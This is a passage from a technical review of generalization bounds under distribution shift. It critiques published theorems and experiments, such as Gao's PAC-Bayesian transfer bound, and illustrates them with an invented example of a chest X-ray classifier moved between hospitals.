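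*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* compared how well the Wasserstein distance and three other measures ranked the coverage gap on six data sets. The coverage gap is the amount by which the prediction sets contain the correct label less often than promised. The Wasserstein distance had a consistently high rank correlation with this gap, which is encouraging. However, it was calculated between distributions of the model's scores, so changes in the inputs that did not affect the scores did not affect the distance. The result is probably weak evidence about distances between whole images.

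*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) instead created shifts of increasing size for a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The network's typical forecasting error rose from 0.05 to 2.7 kilowatts under the most extreme shift. The paper's bound on the increase in expected loss held for all three kinds of shift, though it was tighter for fixed shifts than for uniform or mixture shifts. An older bound based on the Hellinger distance became infinite beyond a certain shift size. The tests show that the paper's bound rises with the damage when researchers control the size of the shift, but a team would still have to estimate the size of a real shift.

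Developers of large pretrained models often do not disclose the training data, so the team cannot measure the distance from those data to hospital B. The team can instead use hospital A as the source. If A's labelled X-rays were not in the training data and the team does not adapt the model to them, the model does not depend on those X-rays, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error at A regardless of the number of parameters. The team must still account for the mismatch between A and B. If A's X-rays were in the training data, the measured error at A may be misleadingly low, and the team may be unable to tell.

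The experiments above do not show how well whole bounds work for such models. Mishra and Liu included a language task that used embeddings from BERT, an older language model, but their bound applies to classifiers. They leave large language models to future work because it is less clear what counts as disagreement between two generated texts.

### A loose bound as a guide for training

Many authors use their bound only to design an algorithm. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) gives the usual argument that, because the target error is at most the training error plus a gap, training should minimize the training error plus a penalty that stands in for the gap.

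Looseness alone does not refute this argument. Write the bound as U(h) = R_T(h) + s(h), where s(h) is the amount by which it exceeds the actual target error. If h_U minimizes the bound and h_T has the lowest target error, then U(h_U) ≤ U(h_T), and therefore

R_T(h_U) ≤ R_T(h_T) + s(h_T) − s(h_U)

If the bound is 80 points too high for every model, minimizing it still selects the model with the lowest target error. If the excess varies between models, minimizing the bound can select a worse one. Suppose one model has a target error of 10% and a bound of 40%, while another has a target error of 20% and a bound of 25%. Minimizing the bound selects the second model, even though its error is higher. The low correlations in the 2021 study suggest that the excess varied a great deal between networks.

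Minimizing the penalty can also raise the training error. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* argues, with supporting results, that this happens in many existing algorithms. It proposes minimizing the penalty only among models whose training error is already as low as possible. Algorithms can also reduce the mismatch term while increasing the unobserved label term, as the map that reversed the labels did.

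The best evidence for bounds as training objectives concerns the sampling term. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reviews work on training networks by directly minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained non-vacuous guarantees this way, and Rivasplata et al. (2019) made the approach practical with ordinary backpropagation. The bound holds for every posterior at once, so it remains valid for the posterior chosen by minimizing it. However, these guarantees cover only data from the training distribution, and they do not show that minimizing a mismatch term lowers the error on another distribution.

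To show that, one would train the same network with and without the mismatch term, tune both versions equally and test them on several targets not used in the tuning. Both the term and the target error should fall, and the error should fall by more than it does under an unrelated penalty of similar strength, since almost any regularization can help a little. Without equal tuning, the comparison is unreliable, as the DomainBed results in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) showed.

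## Checking a published bound line by line

A team that finds a suitable bound in a paper still has to decide whether to trust it. Two theorems discussed above, one about cross-domain errors and one about invariant features, are false as stated. Seven checks catch most such errors. The first three require only the theorem statement, the next two require the proof, and the last two require the paper's experiments.

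1. What can the team calculate? Every term on the right-hand side comes from data, from an assumption or from a quantity nobody can observe. A true risk or a true distance also needs a correction for sampling before data can replace it.
2. Where do target labels enter? If no term uses them, some assumption has to rule out a target with the same inputs and opposite labels.
3. Does anyone know the constants on the target region? *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attributing changes in risk under covariate shift, replaces the largest gradient norm with a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the norms on held-out examples. That is a reasonable estimate, but an upper limit has to cover the steepest 1% too.
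4. Do the inequalities point the right way? Each step has to replace a quantity with something at least as large. Trying a few numbers often finds a step that doesn't.
5. Are the samples independent, both of each other and of everything the proof treats as fixed in advance?
6. Is the final number below the trivial one? It should be below the largest possible loss, and preferably below the error of a program that always gives the same answer.
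7. Does the experiment test the bound, or only a correlation? Half the true error correlates perfectly with the error and is never a valid upper limit. A test has to calculate the right-hand side and compare it with the actual target error.

For the last check, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) warns that existing ways of evaluating bounds can hide a bound's failures. It proposes evaluating them by distributional robustness, meaning how well a bound predicts generalization in the worst of a range of conditions and not only on average.

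### Feature overlap and task entropy

*Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Gao, AAAI 2026) proposes a bound that doesn't use any distance between distributions. (This is not the Gao whose results on distributionally robust optimization appeared above.) Gao avoids distances because targets at similar distances from the source often have very different errors, and attributes these differences to two properties that a team can estimate without target labels.

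The feature overlap rate concerns embeddings. Take the subspace spanned by all source embeddings and project each target embedding onto it. The overlap is the average share of the squared length that survives the projection, so it is 1 if every target embedding lies in the subspace. The effective task complexity treats the target as a mixture of K subtasks with shares p₁, …, p_K, and is the entropy Σ pᵢ · ln(1/pᵢ). With prior π and posterior ρ over classifiers of the embeddings, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

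R_T ≤ R_S + α · (1 − overlap) + β · entropy + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Here α is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the classifier, multiplied by the largest length B of an embedding. β is a constant C that measures how much the subtasks vary. Gao also claims that both penalties shrink as models get larger, and that overlap and entropy together explain over 80% of the variance in target risk across six pairs of language tasks.

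The theorem's assumptions allow reversed labels. Suppose the target has the same inputs as the source, with every label reversed, and consists of a single subtask. The overlap is 1 and the entropy is 0, so both penalties are zero for any α and β. If a classifier fixed in advance makes no errors on the source, then with n = 6,000 and δ = 0.05 the theorem limits its target error to 2.6%, but its actual target error is 100%.

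This could matter in one of Gao's experiments, which uses a sentiment classifier to label pairs of sentences as paraphrases or not, without any training on paraphrases. The paper does not specify which sentiment stands for "paraphrase". Reversing that assignment would change the reported error from 28.2% to 71.8% but leave the source risk, the overlap and the entropy unchanged.

### The steps of the proof

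Write z for a target embedding, z∥ for its projection onto the source subspace and z⊥ for the rest. The argument for the overlap penalty has three steps:

1. Replacing z by z∥ changes the loss by at most a constant times ‖z⊥‖, by the two Lipschitz conditions.
2. The average of ‖z⊥‖ over the target is at most B · √(1 − overlap).
3. B · √(1 − overlap) is at most B · (1 − overlap).

The third step is false whenever the overlap lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself. At an overlap of 0.61, the lowest in the experiments, √(1 − overlap) is 0.62 and 1 − overlap is 0.39. With α = 1, the printed penalty is therefore 23 points too small. The first two steps support only the square-root form, which is looser than the linear form. Gao describes the linear form as a simplification and mistakenly calls the square-root form tighter.

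The theorem would still fail if the square root were restored. Step 1 compares two losses on the target, with and without part of the embedding, so the argument never connects target risk to source risk. When the overlap is 1, the two target losses are equal, but source and target risk can still differ by any amount, as they do when the labels are reversed.

The subspace is also a problem. BERT-base, one of the two models Gao uses, produces 768-dimensional embeddings. Hundreds of thousands of source sentences will almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, which makes the overlap in the theorem exactly 1. The experiments instead use the principal components that account for 95% of the source variance. This gives more informative values, but they are not values of the quantity in the theorem.

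Gao gives no proof for the entropy penalty. Gao states that the variance of the target loss is at most C times the entropy, citing earlier practice, and acknowledges adding this term to the bound "heuristically". The variance claim is false when there is only one subtask, because the entropy is then zero, but a classifier that errs on 10% of cases has a zero-one loss with variance 0.09. Even if it held, limiting the variance of the loss within the target would not limit how far the average target loss exceeds the average source loss.

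The sampling term is also too small for the networks in the experiments. The theorem assumes that the embedding is fixed and accounts only for the classifier on top of it. But Gao fine-tunes BERT on the source task, so the embedding depends on the same examples that the sampling term covers. Measuring the source risk on held-out examples could fix this.

For larger models, Gao divides α and β by a power of the weight norm. This scaling is an assumption about the two constants, so the resulting corollary cannot explain why larger models transfer better.

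### Six pairs of tasks

Gao fine-tuned BERT on one task from GLUE, a benchmark of English language tasks, and tested it on another without further training. The source tasks are MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) and SST-2 (sentiment). The target tasks are RTE (similar to MNLI), MRPC (paraphrases) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are).

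| Source and target | Target risk | Overlap | Entropy | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP to MRPC | 0.209 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| MNLI to RTE | 0.275 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| SST-2 to MRPC | 0.282 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| QQP to RTE | 0.301 | 0.66 | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| MNLI to STS-B | 0.336 | 0.61 | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| SST-2 to STS-B | 0.348 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 0.35 |

In the table, W2 puts the six pairs in the same order as target risk, except that two neighbouring pairs are swapped. Yet Gao says that W2, like the KL divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy, shows no consistent trend with target risk. The next table gives the absolute rank correlations and R², the share of the variance in target risk that a straight line accounts for. Its last column gives R² recalculated from Gao's six rows.

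| Predictor | Rank correlation | R² as published | R² recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| W2 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Feature overlap | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Task entropy | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Gao is right that the first two distances track the risk poorly. But W2 tracks it about as well as the two proposed measures do, and its published R² of 0.09 is far from the value calculated from the published data. The regressions may have included runs that the paper does not list, which would explain the difference.

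Six pairs are too few to rank the predictors, so these results don't make W2 a good one. The second and third pairs differ in risk by 0.7 points, which is less than the standard error of either error rate. Those standard errors are about 2.7 points for RTE, which has 277 development examples, and 2.2 points for MRPC, which has 408. If these two pairs swapped places, W2 would have a rank correlation of 1.00, and overlap and entropy would both have 0.94.

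The six pairs are not independent either, since each target appears twice. The target alone accounts for 75% of the variance in risk, so any quantity that is low for MRPC, higher for RTE and highest for STS-B will look like a good predictor, even if it only reflects how hard the targets are. The risks are also not all on the same scale. For STS-B, Gao uses 1 minus the correlation between predicted and true similarity, which is not an expected loss, so the theorem does not cover it. Three sources and three targets make nine pairs, but the paper reports six without explaining why.

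The entropy calculation must have differed from its description. Gao estimates the subtasks by clustering the target embeddings, with as many clusters as the task has labels. RTE and MRPC have two labels, so their entropy cannot exceed ln 2 = 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The four values reported for these targets run from 0.89 to 1.18, and three of them exceed both limits.

Such comparisons change easily, as a larger study of a related problem shows. Transferability metrics are scores that try to predict which pretrained model will do best on a new task after further training. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy et al., 2022) compared them in 715,000 experiments, while the largest earlier comparison had about 500. Small changes to the source models, the target data or the evaluation measure changed which metric looked best.

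The problem also occurs with medical images. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) drew five random 5% subsets of a collection of 546 breast ultrasound images. One metric ranked a model pretrained on blood cells best on four subsets and worst on the fifth. Fine-tuning results were unstable too. On the full collection, a model pretrained on colon tissue came second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC, a measure less affected by unequal class sizes. Gao reports one risk per pair and model size, with no repeated runs.

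The comparison of model sizes is even weaker evidence for the theory. When Gao replaced BERT-base with the larger BERT-large, target risk fell by 2 to 4 points for every pair, as one would expect whether or not the theory is right. Gao's stronger claim is that entropy matters less for the larger model. If the changes listed in the paper are changes in entropy, the slope of risk against entropy falls from 0.300 to 0.285, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with only six pairs.

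Even a strong correlation here would not test the inequality, because Gao never calculates its right-hand side and gives no values for α, β or the KL divergence. With α = β = 1, the two penalties for the pair with the lowest risk already add up to 0.22 + 0.89 = 1.11, so the bound would be vacuous. A smaller β would lower this total, but there is no derivation to justify one, and a fitted regression slope is not an upper limit. Overlap and entropy may still be useful predictors, which someone could test on many more pairs without relying on the theorem.

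### A bound with a sound proof

*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (Yao, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose treatments for a patient. A second model f̂, trained on earlier patients, predicts how well each one would work. The search may find treatments that f̂ overrates because they are unlike anything in its training data.

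An appendix contains a theorem about this error. Let f be the true outcome, D the list of training inputs and 𝒯 the list of test inputs. Let ε be the average of |f − f̂| over D, and let K and K̂ be the Lipschitz constants of f and f̂. Then

average of |f − f̂| over 𝒯 ≤ ε + (K + K̂) · W1(D, 𝒯)

This is the inequality of Guerra and colleagues, applied to two finite lists. The proof uses the same transport-plan argument as the earlier Wasserstein bounds, and each inequality in it is in the correct direction.

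Because the lists are finite, the theorem needs no sampling term and no probability δ. It holds for every list of test inputs, even inputs that an optimizer chose because f̂ scored them highly. A bound that required independent test inputs would not apply to such a list. The team can calculate ε from its training data, and it can calculate W1 exactly by linear programming.

The bound makes two assumptions about target labels. The same function f gives the outcomes in both lists, so an input can't have reversed labels in the two lists, and the constant K of f limits how fast outcomes can change between inputs. An earlier bound in *Deep Active Learning* (2019), a paper on choosing which examples to label, also splits the transfer gap into one part for the labelling function and one for the predictor. For labels that jump, that bound uses a weaker condition that allows close inputs to have different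 labels with a small probability.

K remains unknown. Yao and colleagues note that constants on a set containing both lists are enough, and are much easier to derive than global ones. This is true for f̂, since the team can evaluate f̂ on every input in both lists and take the largest ratio of output difference to input distance. Doing the same for f requires the true outcomes at the test inputs, and with those the team could calculate the test error directly.

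Suppose f̂ predicts each patient's right weekly dose of a blood thinner with an average training error of 2 mg, W1 is 1.5 and K̂ is 3 mg per unit of distance. If K is also 3, the bound on the average test error is 2 + 6 · 1.5 = 11 mg. If K is 6, the bound is 15.5 mg. When every patient's right dose lies between 20 and 50 mg, the 11 mg bound is informative, but the 15.5 mg bound is useless because always predicting 35 mg is never wrong by more than 15 mg.

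The theorem also treats the outcome as an exact function of the recorded inputs. No such function exists if two patients with the same record and treatment respond differently, as they may. f could instead be the average outcome for patients with the same record and treatment, but then ε would have to be the error against that average, which the team does not observe.

The theorem is harder to apply to the paper's experiments than to prove. Because the outcome depends on both patient and treatment, the theorem needs a limit on the distance between combinations of the two. Yao and colleagues instead limit the distance between proposed and earlier treatments, which is never larger, and leave patients out of the comparison to protect their privacy. In the breast cancer task, f̂ was trained on patients under 65 and tested on older ones. If both groups received the same treatments, the distance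 between treatments would be zero, but the distance between combinations of patient and treatment would not be.

In both cancer tasks, f̂ and the function that stands in for the true outcome are ensembles of decision trees. Their predictions jump at thresholds, so on continuous inputs such as blood values they have no finite global Lipschitz constant, and only the version for finite lists can apply. The lung cancer task also puts patients who responded well in the source and the others in the target. Patients with the same record and treatment can then be on different sides because they responded differently, which breaks the assumption of a single function.

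The experiments compare the quality of the proposed treatments, and the new method ranked 1.2 on average over five tasks, ahead of ten alternatives. This result supports the method as a whole, including its use of medical knowledge, but Yao and colleagues do not calculate the right-hand side of the theorem for any task.

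## Measuring target error when the bound is too loose

If radiologists at hospital B label some of the hospital's X-rays, the team can count the classifier's mistakes on them. If the classifier was fixed beforehand and the images are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided 95% margin of 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 images and 13.6 for 100.

In the invented example from the first section, the classifier errs on 13% of B's images, and the upper bound on its error was 22%. The table shows the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on that error if a labelled sample had the same 13% error rate.

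| Images read at B | Mistakes | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 25.2% | 19.9% |
| 1,000 | 130 | 16.9% | 14.9% |

With exact binomial probabilities, even 100 readings give a tighter upper limit on the error than the bound did. The team also no longer needs the 5% label term, which it had to guess, because the mistakes in the sample already reflect any change in scanners, patients or reading standards. The margin doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the size of the network or the distance between the hospitals' data. A distance-based bound is usually looser because it has to cover every loss function or labelling rule that its assumptions allow, while the sample tests one classifier at one hospital.

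### Conditions on the sample

The images have to be a random sample of those the hospital will use the classifier on. If B sends the X-rays its radiologists discussed at a case conference, they are probably harder than average, and no margin corrects for that. If B sends several images per patient, n is the number of patients.

The margin also depends on the team not tuning the classifier on the sample. The team can still use the sample to choose the best of 20 finished classifiers if it divides δ by 20, which raises the margin for 1,000 images from 4.3 points to 5.8. Retraining on the sample makes the margin invalid.

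Finally, the sample describes B only at the time B collected it. The team could draw 1,000 new images every month for a year, but each of the twelve intervals would need a margin of 5.6 points for all of them to hold at the same time with 95% confidence.

A sample large enough to estimate the overall error can be too small to estimate the errors that matter most. If 5% of B's patients have pneumonia, 1,000 images include about 50 from patients with the disease, and the margin for the share of pneumonia cases the classifier misses is about 19 percentage points. Certifying a very low error rate also takes many labels, since the classifier must read about 300 images without a mistake before the team can conclude that its error is below 1%.

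### Target labels as training data

The team can also train on B's readings, and it may want to know how many of A's X-rays one reading from B is worth. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, answer this with a quantity they call the transfer exponent, ρ. Write E_S(h) and E_T(h) for the excess error of a model, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest in the class. Then ρ is an exponent for which some constant C satisfies

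C · E_S(h) ≥ E_T(h)^ρ  for every h in H

Suppose pneumonia is present exactly when an image's brightness exceeds some threshold. Near that threshold, B's brightness values are spread evenly, while the density of A's values is proportional to their distance from it. A model whose threshold is off by t then misclassifies a share of images proportional to t at B and to t² at A, so ρ is 2. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01% at A guarantees only that the error at B is at most 1%.

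With n_S labelled source examples, n_T labelled target examples and VC dimension V, the best guarantee on the target excess error is of order

min { (V/n_S)^(1/((2 − β_S)ρ)), (V/n_T)^(1/(2 − β_T)) }

up to logarithmic factors. Each β lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 when the labels have no noise. In that case n_S source examples are worth about n_S^(1/ρ) target examples, if we ignore V and the constants. A's 6,000 X-rays are worth 6,000 readings from B when ρ = 1, but about 77 when ρ = 2 and 18 when ρ = 3.

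The minimum in the formula means that training only on the more informative sample is as good as possible up to constants. But the team doesn't know ρ, so it doesn't know which sample that is. Choosing between the two models by their accuracy on held-out readings from B adds an error of order 1/√n_T, which can be much larger than the error of the better model. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead minimize the training error at A, but only among models whose training error at B is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. This achieves the best rate without requiring ρ. Even if A's data are misleading, the constraint preserves the rate that B's readings alone would give.

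Their analysis also shows that a distance can greatly overstate the difficulty of transfer. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 2] and target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with the correct threshold at 1/2 in both. A wrong threshold errs at most twice as often on the target as on the source, so ρ = 1 and the target error goes to zero as source data accumulate. But a threshold's error rates on the two domains can differ by as much as 25 percentage points, and a bound that adds this maximum difference never falls below 25%, however many source examples the team collects. Transfer can also be easier in one direction than in the other, which symmetric distances such as W1 cannot capture.

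If readings from A and B have different prices, another of their algorithms buys readings from both in batches whose cost doubles each round. It stops when B's readings are enough by themselves, or when all models that fit A's data about equally well also agree on B's unlabelled images. The total cost is within a logarithmic factor of the cheapest possible, provided that the best model at A is also best at B. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe these procedures as theoretical. The procedures also require a model class fixed in advance. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) shows that when the learner must choose the class too, in some cases no procedure matches one that knows the distributions, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

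### Computing a limit with a critic

When B sends images without readings, the team can use Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, described earlier. Their bound replaces the supremum over all pairs of models with the assumption that the critic's disagreement with the classifier rises at least as much from A to B as the classifier's true error does.

The computation has four steps:

1. Keep the trained network fixed and take its features, or its logits, as the critic's inputs.
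2. Train a linear critic. On A's images, the loss penalizes disagreement with the network's answer. On B's images, it penalizes giving that answer a higher score than the average of the other classes.
3. Repeat with different starting values and settings, and keep the critic with the largest difference in disagreement on held-out images.
4. Add that difference and the sampling term to the network's error on held-out images from A.

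The sampling term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Each source image can change the total by up to 2/n_S, because it enters both the error and the disagreement, while each target image can change it by up to 1/n_T. Summed over all images, the squares of these ranges come to 4/n_S + 1/n_T, so source images matter more. In the earlier example with 6,000 images from each hospital, quadrupling the images from A would reduce the term from 4.4 points to 2.8, while quadrupling those from B would reduce it only to 4.0.

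Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image data sets. With logits as inputs, the limits held in 98.9% of cases for ordinary networks and 75% for domain-adversarial ones, the same rates as in the later tests by Mishra and Liu. The sampling term probably accounts for some of this reliability. Without it, the limits for ordinary networks held in only 75.6% of cases, and those that failed overestimated accuracy by 7.7 points on average. With 1,000 images per domain, the sum of the measured terms has a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, so unless the samples were much smaller, the critic must have disagreed too little in some tests and the sampling term made up the difference. This fits the later finding that the loss in step 2 does not reliably produce the largest disagreement.

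Adversarial training limits Δ, the critic's rate of disagreement with the network at hospital B minus its rate at hospital A. Any critic can serve as a test of where an image came from if we guess "A" when it agrees with the network and "B" when it disagrees. With equally many images from each hospital, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. If adversarial training ensures that no such test is right more than 55% of the time, Δ cannot exceed 10 percentage points, whatever the true error at B.

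### Predictors without a guarantee

Other methods estimate the error at B without guaranteeing an upper bound. The simplest uses the network's average confidence on B's images, where confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer, as its predicted accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of A's held-out images above it equals the network's accuracy on those images. If the network is right on 94% of them, and 94% have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 85% of B's images exceed 0.7, ATC predicts 85% accuracy at B.

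A team can also estimate target accuracy from a pattern across many networks. *Accuracy on the Line*, by John Miller and co-authors, reported in 2021 that on several image data sets, accuracy on the target is close to a linear function of accuracy on the source, after a transformation of both scales. A team could fit this line to networks whose accuracy at B it knows and use it to estimate the accuracy of a new one, but that requires labels from B. Christina Baek and co-authors found in 2022 that the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. If the agreement line maps 94% at A to 85% at B, a network with 94% accuracy at A should have about 85% accuracy at B.

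The relation between source and target accuracy does not always hold. Miller and co-authors found it weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. In 2023, Damien Teney and co-authors showed that the two accuracies can be inversely related on real data sets, and argued that earlier researchers had missed such cases because of the models they selected. Amartya Sanyal and co-authors reported in 2024 that label noise together with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation, and that larger data sets do not necessarily prevent this.

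A shortcut can produce such a reversal. In the earlier example, technicians mark sick patients' images at A and healthy patients' images at B, so the more a network relies on the mark, the better it does at A and the worse it does at B. It will probably also be confident in its wrong answers at B, and other networks that use the mark will agree with it.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these predictors on 29 data sets, using 1,444 trained networks. For each data set, it calculated the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the networks' actual accuracy, and called a predictor effective if this correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows eight of the data sets.

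| Data set | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Effective predictors, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New collection of photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
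| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Patient groups in chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The paper concludes that current predictors do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, which is too harsh on the best ones, ATC and agreement. Their average correlations are 0.86 and 0.91 on the four data sets with synthetic corruptions, and 0.65 and 0.63 on the other 25, but each predictor still exceeds 0.7 on 16 of those 25. The results vary widely from one natural shift to another, and a team cannot tell from its unlabelled data whether its own shift is one where these predictors work well.

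The results are most discouraging for the two hospital data sets in the last rows of the table, Camelyon17 and CheXpert. On both, choosing the network with the highest score predicted from agreement would tend to select one of the worse ones. The CheXpert test uses the patient group on which networks do worst. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to shortcuts. In a collection of portraits where most blond people are women, for example, networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues also took a data set of pictures in different styles and split it by category, which creates no such shortcut. There, the average correlation of five predictors stayed between 0.64 and 0.79.

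Rank correlation also doesn't measure how far the estimates are from the true accuracy. A predictor that overestimates every network's accuracy by 20 points still has a rank correlation of 1. ATC overestimated accuracy in most of Mishra and Liu's tests. All these predictors use only the inputs and the networks' outputs, so they give the same estimate for two hospitals with identical images and opposite labels.

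### Algorithms that may refuse

An algorithm could also decline to make a promise when the target looks too different. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either returns a classifier or refuses. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

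- Soundness: if it returns a classifier, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, it returns a classifier.

The definition restricts the labels but makes no assumption about the target inputs. In the basic version, a single rule from a known class must label both domains without error. If no rule in the class fits both perfectly, the guaranteed error bound becomes ε plus a constant times the joint error λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

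For example, suppose the classifier is a threshold on brightness, and that A's brightest healthy image reads 49.8 and its darkest pneumonia image reads 50.1. The true threshold lies between these readings, so any image from B outside this gap has a known label. If 30 of 6,000 images from B fall inside the gap, any threshold in it misclassifies at most 0.5% of the sample, and adding a one-sided Hoeffding margin of 1.6 points gives a limit of 2.1% on the error at B. If 2,000 fall inside, the learner refuses.

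With many coordinates, the set of uncertain inputs can be hard to identify, so most of the algorithms compare moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. The learner refuses if the target's moments up to some degree differ from those of the source distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The argument requires the labelling rule to lie between two polynomials that are close to each other on the source.

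Klivans and colleagues prove guarantees for these classes, where d is the number of coordinates:

| Model class | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers through the origin | Log-concave, standardized | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All linear classifiers, no label errors | Normal | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All linear classifiers | Normal or random bits | About d^O(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

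They also cover intersections of linear classifiers and shallow logical formulas. For convex sets, they prove that any such learner needs time exponential in d, whereas learning without a shift takes time exponential only in about √d. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial for a fixed ε can still be impractical. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the running time in the second row is about 40,000 steps and the one in the third is 10²⁰⁰.

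*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to networks that predict a number. It allows any Lipschitz activation but requires the tails of the training distribution to fall faster than exponentially. It proves a fully polynomial running time only for networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations, under stronger conditions on the training data.

None of these results covers a deep network trained on X-rays. Completeness is also a weak requirement, since a learner can satisfy it while refusing every target that differs at all from the source. If B has a different scanner, the learner might always refuse. Still, the team can learn from a refusal that it needs readings from B, which it can't learn from a loose bound or a confident prediction.

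### Choosing by the available data

If B can supply readings, the team should first set aside a random part of them for testing. With 1,000 readings, keeping 500 for the test gives a two-sided margin of 6.1 points and leaves 500 for training. In the example with ρ = 2, those 500 training readings would be more useful than all 6,000 X-rays from A. If the classifier from A is already good enough, the team can use all 1,000 readings for testing.

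If B can supply only images, without readings, the choice of method depends on which assumption the team can defend. Importance weighting is appropriate when B's radiologists would read an image the same way A's do and every kind of image at B also occurs at A. If some kinds of image occur only at B, a critic trained on the network's features is the more cautious choice, but those features should not be ones that adversarial training has aligned. ATC and agreement can help the team decide which of several hospitals to ask for readings first, but a favorable prediction does not justify skipping the readings.

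Hospital C has not opened, so any limit on the classifier's error there must assume either a radius or that C resembles the hospitals already studied. Soon after C opens, the team can replace that assumption with a measurement by running the classifier with its predictions hidden while C's radiologists read every image as usual. After the first 1,000 patients, with one image each, the team would know the error for that period to within 4.3 points.
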